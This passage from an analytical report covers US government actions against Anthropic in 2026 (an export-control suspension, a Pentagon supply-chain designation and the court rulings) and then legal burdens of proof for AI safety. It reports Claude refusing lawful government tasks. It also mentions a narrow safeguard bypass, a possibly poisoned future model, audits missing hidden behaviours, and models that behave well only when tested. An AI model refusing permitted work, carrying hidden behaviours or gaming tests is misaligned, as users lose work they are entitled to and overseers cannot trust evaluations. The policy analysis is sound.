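A government that believes a model is an immediate danger may act before assembling its evidence, whereas a regulator that samples a developer's records before deciding needs weeks or months. The developer still knows the model better than any official does, but it has to comply with the government's order while contesting it. The US government put Anthropic in this position twice in 2026, in March and June.

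### The export-control letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

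CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality that evening. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so some people who could have tested the government's concern may have lost access too.

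Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Reuters later obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays Reuters' report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

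These accounts are compatible, since Lutnick could name the people he feared without giving evidence of what they could do. But they describe different concerns. Anthropic could answer a concern about a bypass by showing that the bypass achieved little, which would do little to address the concern that foreign intelligence services would benefit from using the models at all. Anthropic's public reply dealt almost entirely with the bypass.

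Anthropic argued that the method worked only in particular circumstances, unlike a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It had reviewed a demonstration that used the method to find a few minor software flaws, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass.

When Anthropic released Fable, it said that every developer's safeguards had narrow weaknesses and that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. Its safety claim was that bypasses would be either narrow or very expensive to develop, and that monitoring would catch people who used them. One narrow bypass doesn't contradict this claim. The government would have needed to show that the method worked broadly or gave users an ability they couldn't get from another model.

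Officials could have checked the second point quickly by giving the same tasks to Fable, with the bypass, and to several rival models. They already knew the model from the weeks before its release, when the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations worked with Anthropic to attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal bypass. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours the US government contributed or what its testers concluded, so the total is little help in judging whether officials had doubts before the release.

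### Speed, secrecy and a standard

A government has good reasons to act quickly in such a case and to limit what it discloses. If a foreign intelligence service can use a dangerous model, discussion prolongs its access. Officials may have learned of the threat from a source they can't reveal. If a written description of a bypass leaked, other people could also learn to use it.

These reasons justify acting before a hearing much better than denying one altogether. Keeping the bypass secret from Anthropic also protected little, because the company had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The government would have had a stronger reason to withhold intelligence about China or Russia.

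Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but if every model has such weaknesses, finding one can't distinguish a dangerous model from the rest. The lack of a defined standard, which Hashim criticized, therefore matters.

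A usable standard would specify which added abilities matter and which existing models to compare against. The developer could then test its model against the standard before release, and a judge could ask whether officials had applied it. Without a standard, a judge has little to check except whether the government had the power to issue the order.

Even court review may be limited for export controls. If the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority in this area, the law exempts its decision from most of the ordinary rules on court review. Two courts have examined the government's March action, which rested on other laws.

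### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In June, the government considered a model too dangerous, but its developer defended the model. In the March dispute, the developer said its model wasn't reliable enough for certain uses, but the government wanted to be free to use it for those purposes.

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

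After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that under one of these laws, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore challenged the designation under that law there, and challenged the other designation and the two announcements in a district court in California.

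### A slim record in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She described the government's record as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote one business day after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

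Michael's main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He repeated this in a court declaration dated 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped it and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

Anthropic had much better evidence on this point, and the government did not rebut it. Once the department has installed a Claude model, the model doesn't change. Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it for operations.

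The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. According to Lin, this left "trust" as the only concern specific to Anthropic, and the government's distrust rested largely on the company's public criticism.

She also found it hard to reconcile the alleged danger with officials' actions. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which implied the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

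### "Ample support" in Washington

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and a recent dispute over a military operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

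RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to press articles that Anthropic put in the record.

Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same events and given them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals in 2025, but it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

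The judges also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Katsas, quoted by MeriTalk, wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both could be right, because Anthropic can't see or stop a particular use on the department's systems but could train its next model to refuse that kind of request. The department could detect such a change by including those requests in its tests before installing the model.

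The table sets out the main differences. For the D.C. Circuit, it also draws on accounts by National Law Review and MeriTalk.

| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252: the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | 41 U.S.C. § 4713: the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
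| Standard of review | Deferential: Anthropic had to show that the designation was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". On free speech, the government had to show it would have acted anyway | Deferential: the majority asked whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable and within his powers |
| Claude's restrictions | Open contract terms and ordinary safeguards, with no sign of planned sabotage | Deliberate manipulation of how the product works, whatever the motive |
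| Due process | Violated, because Anthropic had no notice or chance to reply beforehand and the government showed no urgency | Satisfied by prompt notice and a chance to reply afterward |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Dissent | None, since one judge decided the case | Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have limited the law to hostile or deceptive conduct |

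The statutes define "supply chain risk" differently, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other on its meaning. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but in his view § 4713 didn't require one.

Henderson thought he had read "manipulate" too broadly. The law lists it alongside sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, so she would have limited it to similar acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. According to National Law Review, the ruling might also make a company a supply chain risk if it can cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay.

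On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

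In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. MeriTalk describes the result after September as mixed. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and contract work, and Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions stayed in place.

### Which questions were about safety

In much of the litigation, the judges had to decide what "manipulate" means, whether officials wanted to punish a critic, and whether a supplier can insist on its own terms. These questions had little to do with how Claude behaves. Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but she objected to the label and to sanctions that went far beyond ending a contract.

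A few technical questions did matter, including whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on the department's systems. The evidence clearly showed that it could not.

The risk from a new version is harder to dismiss. Lin noted that the department tests each model before using it, and that the government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change. The government could have cited the AuditBench experiments, in which an AI investigator often missed hidden behaviors even with its best tool. The department's tests may be better, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has nothing hidden in it. This evidence would have strengthened the government's case about AI models in general, though it wouldn't have explained why officials singled out Anthropic.

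The department could measure whether Claude would refuse a lawful military task at a critical moment. It has its own version of the model, Claude Gov, and already tests models with prompts that resemble real work. If Claude Gov completed 3,000 representative tasks without a refusal, its true refusal rate on such tasks would probably be below 0.1 percent. Lin's order contains no such figure from either side. Instead, the parties argued over a remark by one executive and a civilian agency's trouble with a different version of Claude.

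Anthropic claimed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and told the department that it based this judgment on training and testing the model. At the February meeting, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but didn't want any supplier to have a veto. Neither ruling depended on whether Anthropic was right about the weapons. Although the Pentagon won in Washington, the judges didn't find that Claude was unsafe or that it was safe enough for autonomous weapons.

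### What deference does to the evidence

Lin also deferred to the government, writing that "even according maximum deference" she could find no basis for suspecting covert sabotage. Deference therefore can't fully explain why the rulings differed, and the statutes also required evidence of different things.

Section 3252 required the department to have a reason to think that Anthropic might act as an adversary. The department had almost no evidence of the company's secret intentions, which is hard to get. The majority read § 4713 as requiring only evidence of what the product does, and Anthropic had supplied that by publishing how it trains Claude to refuse some requests. RedState quotes Katsas as writing that manipulation of this kind was a "certainty", even if Anthropic did it with "noble intentions". A developer that publishes details of its safeguards can therefore help the government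 prove a case against it.

The court's deference to the department further reduced the amount of evidence needed. A judge deciding the question afresh would want to know how often Claude refuses military tasks, how serious the consequences would be, and whether a rival model would do better. The majority asked only whether the department's worry was reasonable. A few refusals and a dispute about one operation can make a worry reasonable without anyone estimating how likely the failure is. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail. Such a failure would be grave, but it could still be very unlikely.

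The judges differed in the same way over alternatives to exclusion. Both laws require the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered any such measures and found only standard wording. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit accepted that he could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of reviewing every system that used Claude. A reason that a court finds plausible can therefore largely substitute for a documented comparison of alternatives.

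There are good arguments for giving the government this much room. Judges have little experience of running military operations, and people could die if a model fails during one. Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the D.C. case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He agreed with her that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security".

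These arguments for deference are strongest on purely military questions, such as how much risk of a refusal a commander can accept. They are much weaker on whether a supplier can remotely switch off a model. A judge can decide that from technical evidence, and in this case the official who made the claim was wrong. If courts defer to an agency on both kinds of question, it can win even if its record contains a technical mistake.

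The rules about which evidence a judge may consider matter as much as the degree of deference. Judges normally work from the agency's record, so they may never see the best technical evidence if the agency didn't ask the developer how its model works. Lin could consider Anthropic's declarations when deciding its constitutional claims, because review of those claims isn't confined to the agency's record. She used one of the declarations in the challenge to the designation, but mainly as background on technology that the record didn't explain. A developer without a constitutional claim might have found it much harder to get its evidence before a court.

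Better evidence would not have resolved every disagreement between the two courts. Both knew that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company's public statements. The D.C. Circuit treated this partly as evidence that officials weren't retaliating for speech, because they still wanted a deal. Lin thought it showed that they didn't really fear sabotage. She also required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's criticism, so uncertainty about the officials' motives counted against the government.

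### Notice before a decision

Agencies can avoid some errors by telling a company what they suspect and letting it answer before they act. Anthropic learned of the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works on its systems, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. She concluded that the government had denied the company due process.

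She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from 18 August about Hesai, a company the government had labeled a "Chinese military company". Unless the government can show a specific need for urgency, that decision requires it to notify the company first, disclose the unclassified material and allow at least a written reply. Five weeks later, a panel of the same court found that notifying Anthropic after the fact was enough. Anthropic cites this apparent conflict in its rehearing request.

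Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. An agency head can delay both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterward. Hegseth used this exception. The department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, three months after making it, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). An official who has publicly announced a decision and is defending it in court has strong reasons not to change it.

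The two courts also differed on whether the missing steps mattered. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit majority considered them harmless because an earlier reply "would not have affected" the Secretary's decision. Lin applied a stricter test, under which any uncertainty about the effect of a serious procedural failure counts against the agency. She thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

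The majority may well have been right that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, since he had called his decision final. But if a missing hearing is harmless whenever the official would not have listened, the officials least willing to listen face the least legal risk in skipping one. An earlier reply from Anthropic would also have put its technical evidence in the record, where a court could see it even if the Secretary ignored it.

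A developer may never recover what it loses while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Within weeks of the designation, more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved some government work to a competitor's model. Lin's temporary order came 17 days after Anthropic sued.

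In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. Mondaq notes that they still recognized the financial harm as irreparable, because Anthropic couldn't recover the money from the government even if it later won. Anthropic is large enough to survive such a loss and pay for lawsuits in two courts, but a small developer that sold mainly to the government might close before any judge ruled.

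It is hard to see why the department couldn't have waited for a reply. It allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, presumably because it needed time to replace a model its staff were using. Michael dropped his main technical claim seven days after repeating it in court. The department could have given Anthropic a week to answer the memorandum and still used Claude for almost six months afterward.

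## Burdens of proof and presumptions when evidence is missing

A week's notice would have let Anthropic supply evidence it already had. In other disputes, nobody has gathered the evidence, or one side has lost it or won't hand it over. Someone still has to decide, so the burden of proof determines who loses. Placing that burden on the side that could have kept the evidence narrows the resource gap, while placing it on the side that never had the evidence widens it.

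### How sure a regulator has to be

Suppose a regulator must either restrict a model or clear it, and p is the probability that it would cause serious harm. C1 is the cost of a wrong restriction, such as lost revenue and lost benefits to users. C2 is the cost of a wrong clearance. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe. Clearing it has an expected cost of p × C2. Restriction is the cheaper choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to

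p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, the more-likely-than-not test that most civil courts use. If a wrong clearance is 20 times as harmful as a wrong restriction, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A 10 percent risk then justifies restriction even though it fails the civil test. If a wrong restriction does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 2 units from clearing the model and 0.9 from restricting it.

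The threshold also affects who has to produce evidence. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a fault that causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses.

| Cost of a wrong clearance, compared with a wrong restriction | Threshold | Decision if nobody adds evidence | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Clear | Evidence more than 9 times as likely to come from a faulty model as from a sound one |
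| 5 times as high | 17% | Clear | Evidence more than 1.8 times as likely to come from a faulty model |
| 20 times as high | 4.8% | Restrict | About 8,000 trials without a failure |
| 100 times as high | 1% | Restrict | About 24,000 trials without a failure |

A high threshold requires the challenger, who may have no access to the model, to find the evidence, while a low one requires the developer to do so. Running 8,000 trials at $10 each would cost $80,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

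Nobody can measure C1 and C2 exactly, and each side has a reason to exaggerate the harm from the mistake it fears. But the regulator may not need exact figures, because at a 10 percent risk, restriction is the better choice whenever a wrong clearance would do more than nine times as much harm as a wrong restriction. She can also reduce C1 by making the restriction temporary, although Anthropic lost business within weeks of its designation, which shows that even a short restriction can be expensive.

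### Arguing that a model is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer carrying the burden of proof write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. Nuclear regulators already work this way and must approve a safety case before they license a plant.

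A safety case states an objective, an argument, the conditions under which the argument holds, and the supporting evidence. Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. A developer might argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, list the abilities the model would need, and supply tests showing that it lacks them.

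Placing the burden of proof on developers gives the work to the party with the most knowledge, but it also lets them choose the argument, the assumptions and the tests. Buhl and colleagues warn that a weak safety case may pass because the review is subjective. A regulator that relies on developers to identify good safety practices may also develop less expertise of its own.

Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, one of which is false, and the regulator has time to check five at random. She has a 25 percent chance of finding the false one. An expert would do better by checking the most doubtful claims, but a regulator with less expertise may not know which those are. Even an honest developer could mislead her. If each of the 20 claims is independently 99 percent likely to be true, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one is false. A false claim may leave an unnoticed gap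 in the argument, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The main alternative is specific rules, which are easier to check but can go out of date or leave loopholes. Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for the most advanced models because the technology changes quickly, and suggest adding fixed rules for risks that people understand better. They also recommend that reviewers rerun some of the developer's tests. Rerunning tests would be more likely to expose an error like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a negative one.

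### When a defendant withholds evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the burden of proof on the injured person but shifts part of it if the defendant withholds evidence. It covers defective products and counts software as a product, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by calling its chatbot a service. The injured person must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

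Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible. Suppose a family has part of a relative's conversation with a chatbot and says it caused him psychological harm. A court could order the developer to hand over the rest of the conversation, its self-harm flags and its internal tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. The developer can ask for evidence from the family too, if it shows that it needs this for its defense.

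If the developer doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the family shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the family establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A developer would probably dispute this presumption of causation if the person's distress had several possible causes.

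Article 10 also helps a family that receives the evidence and still can't prove its case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. But the family must first show that the defect or link in question is likely. This still requires some expertise, so the directive reduces the resource gap but doesn't remove it.

The developer can rebut every presumption. It might withhold damaging logs and then rebut the resulting presumption with a favorable test, so a judge should ask why it produced the test but not the logs. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers may rely on this defense often, because investigators with good tools frequently fail to find a model's hidden behaviors.

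Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A developer that never tested its chatbot with suicidal users has no results to withhold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help an opponent in court. Unless companies must run tests and keep records, a presumption based on withheld evidence can therefore reward them for writing nothing down.

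The directive also leaves out many disputes over model safety. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury or for damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face couldn't use it against OpenAI. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so most models now in use fall outside it. The Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the incidents involving AI agents.

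### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) later counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act.

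Germany published its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). At least four of the 27 states have adopted the rules, and probably a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish in the fall. People in the other states may have to wait for the new rules, because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. Until those states pass their own laws, their judges can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

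The laws also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the requirement that a claimant show "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. German courts can order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, which would help a claimant like Derek Mobley, whose evidence was split between Workday and its customers. But A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that if such a company refuses, its refusal doesn't create a presumption of defect, although the court can penalize the company.

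At a parliamentary hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner predicted that Germany's disclosure rule would affect disputes before anyone sued. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarizes his argument that a defendant with good evidence would show it early to deter a hopeless claim. If he is right, a defendant's silence before a lawsuit will suggest to the claimant that it lacks such evidence.

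### Lost logs in the United States

US courts can draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or lost it. Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can treat a disputed fact as proved if a party disobeys a disclosure order.

The rule is more lenient about lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept the records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace them. Even then, the judge can tell a jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party only if she finds that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was merely careless, she can order only milder measures to repair the harm to the other side's case.

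A developer that routinely deletes chats after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit, risks no adverse inference. If it deletes them after it has reason to expect one, the claimant has to prove intent, and the best evidence of intent is probably in the developer's own messages. The EU presumption doesn't require intent, but European courts may have to decide whether deleting a log before anyone asks for it counts as failing to disclose it.

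### A British proposal

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, proposed letting defendants in product liability cases choose how to deal with missing evidence. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) explains that the choice would arise only if the claimant had an arguable case but exceptional difficulty in proving it. The defendant could then try to prove that the product wasn't defective, and pay full damages if it couldn't, or accept the alleged defect and pay a share of the damages, starting at 50 percent. Either way, the claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

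Suppose the damages are £1 million and it would cost the developer £100,000 to prove that its model was sound. Ignoring other legal costs, fighting is cheaper than paying half the damages only if the developer has more than a 60 percent chance of winning. A developer with strong evidence would fight and one with weak evidence would pay, so its choice would be a clue to how strong it thinks its evidence is. This works badly for small claims. If the damages were £100,000 and the proof cost the same, even a developer certain to win would save money by paying half.

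Legal 500 objects that there is little if any empirical evidence that current law favors defendants, since a claim may have failed because it was weak. The lawsuits that Cen and colleagues collected can't show whether the law favors defendants, because they aren't a representative sample. The consultation closes in January 2027.

### Making a provider bet on its own model

A regulator can also design a test so that a provider with an unsafe model expects to lose money by taking it. A test that costs $50,000 to enter, wrongly passes 5 percent of unsafe models and leads to a license worth $10 million would not do this. Each unsafe model entered would bring the provider an average of $500,000 for a $50,000 fee. A provider could enter 20 unsafe models for $1 million and expect one to pass.

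*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) requires the fee to be at least as large as the license's value multiplied by an unsafe model's chance of passing. In this example, the regulator could raise the fee to $500,000 or reduce the false-pass rate to 0.5 percent. A provider whose safe model has an 80 percent chance of passing would expect $8 million and still enter. But if the test is so strict that safe models seldom pass, their providers will stay away too.

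The main theorem of Singh and colleagues states when a regulator can design a scheme that attracts every compliant provider and no others. It is possible only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary.)

Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse at least 85 percent of dangerous requests about biology and the same share of those about hacking. Model A refuses 98 percent of the biology requests but only 78 percent of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 88 percent in both categories and passes without improving either model.

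No system of fees and licenses can admit this provider and keep out the other two. If entering would lose money for A and B, it would also lose money for a mixture, because the mixture's expected earnings are the average of theirs. The regulator has to either exclude the mixture, even though it meets the rule, or change the rule. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing a worst-category score with a weighted average. In this example, that rule would be enforceable but would protect people less, because model A would pass on a simple average of 88 percent while still answering 22 percent of the dangerous hacking requests.

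In a test of the approach on simple image classifiers that told land birds from water birds, a classifier that relied on the background couldn't earn back its fee of 15 units, while one trained to rely on it less reached the maximum license value of 250. In a fairness simulation, the rules allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups, but some providers with a gap of 0.5 stayed out because the test couldn't reliably show that they complied.

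These experiments differ greatly from a dispute over an advanced model. The scheme assumes that providers are rational and care about expected profit. It also assumes that test results reflect ordinary use, so a provider could still get a license for a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Legislators face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate at all. A law that anticipates the wrong danger can impose costs for years without making anyone safer. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. It calls for research on how much AI adds to existing risks, and for a plan that matches policies to different conditions.

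Casper and colleagues reply that a demand for strong evidence favors the companies that control it. They cite Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. There is also more evidence about harms that are easy to measure or have already happened. Nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, although this history can't show whether a particular call for evidence is sincere.

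They also point out that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article didn't list. The article later added a notice that some affiliations were missing. The omission is a reason to read the proposals carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify delaying rules on what developers may do with their systems. But they want immediate rules on how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a registry and incident reporting but, according to Casper and colleagues, don't specify the role of regulators.

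A requirement to report information usually needs less evidence of danger than a ban because it costs far less, which lowers the decision threshold. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a register costs developers $1 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if a danger proves real. It is worth having if the chance of that danger is above 0.02 percent. A ban that costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm is worth having only if the chance is above 50 percent.

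California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on reporting. Casper and colleagues were probably too optimistic in calling the downsides of registration "practically negligible", since officials can receive more documents than they can read, or summaries they can't check. But it is hard to see how a legislature waiting for evidence could get it if developers have no duty to provide it.

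### Proving a negative, and who can afford to

A reversed burden doesn't have to require developers to prove that a model will never cause serious harm, which they can fairly object nobody can do. In the earlier example, 8,000 clean trials were enough to bring a 10 percent risk below the threshold. In a lawsuit, the developer has to answer only a claim about one alleged defect and one injury.

The objection is much stronger for rare catastrophes. A developer would need about 30 million incident-free years of operation to show from experience alone that the yearly risk was below one in 10 million. It has to argue instead that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, and this argument will fail as models improve. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers shouldn't deploy such systems until they can make an adequate case. For the most capable models, a reversed burden could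 therefore amount to a ban of unknown length. Whether that is justified depends on C1, which includes the benefits people would lose during the ban, and C2.

Companies also object to the cost. At the German hearing, Julian Kulaga of the Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that weak protection for trade secrets could make products more expensive. A fixed cost hurts small companies most. If a safety case cost $2 million, it would take 0.02 percent of annual revenue from a developer earning $10 billion and 40 percent from one earning $5 million. Test fees raise the same problem. If a license is worth $10 billion and unsafe models pass 1 percent of the time, the fee has to be at least $100 million, which would exclude every small provider unless the regulator based fees on expected revenue. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that shifting the burden may strengthen large, well-funded companies.

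The costs seem bearable to Buhl and colleagues because only a few well-funded companies develop the most advanced models, though they aren't sure this will last. A regulator could protect small companies by applying the burden only to models with dangerous abilities or very large numbers of users. Exempting a company just because it is small would be risky, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whoever built it.

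Under the European Union's directive, a small business that builds a product on another company's model can be liable as the manufacturer, even if the defect is in the model. It would then have to rebut a presumption with training records and test results that belong to its supplier. The injured person can also sue the supplier, but if she sues only the business, it may have as little access to the evidence as she does.

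## Neutral experts and funding for the weaker party

An injured person who obtains a developer's test records still needs an expert to explain them to a judge, and money to pay the expert. Courts and legislatures have tried several ways to provide the expert or the money, mostly in disputes over medicine, pollution and electricity prices.

### Getting an expert past the judge

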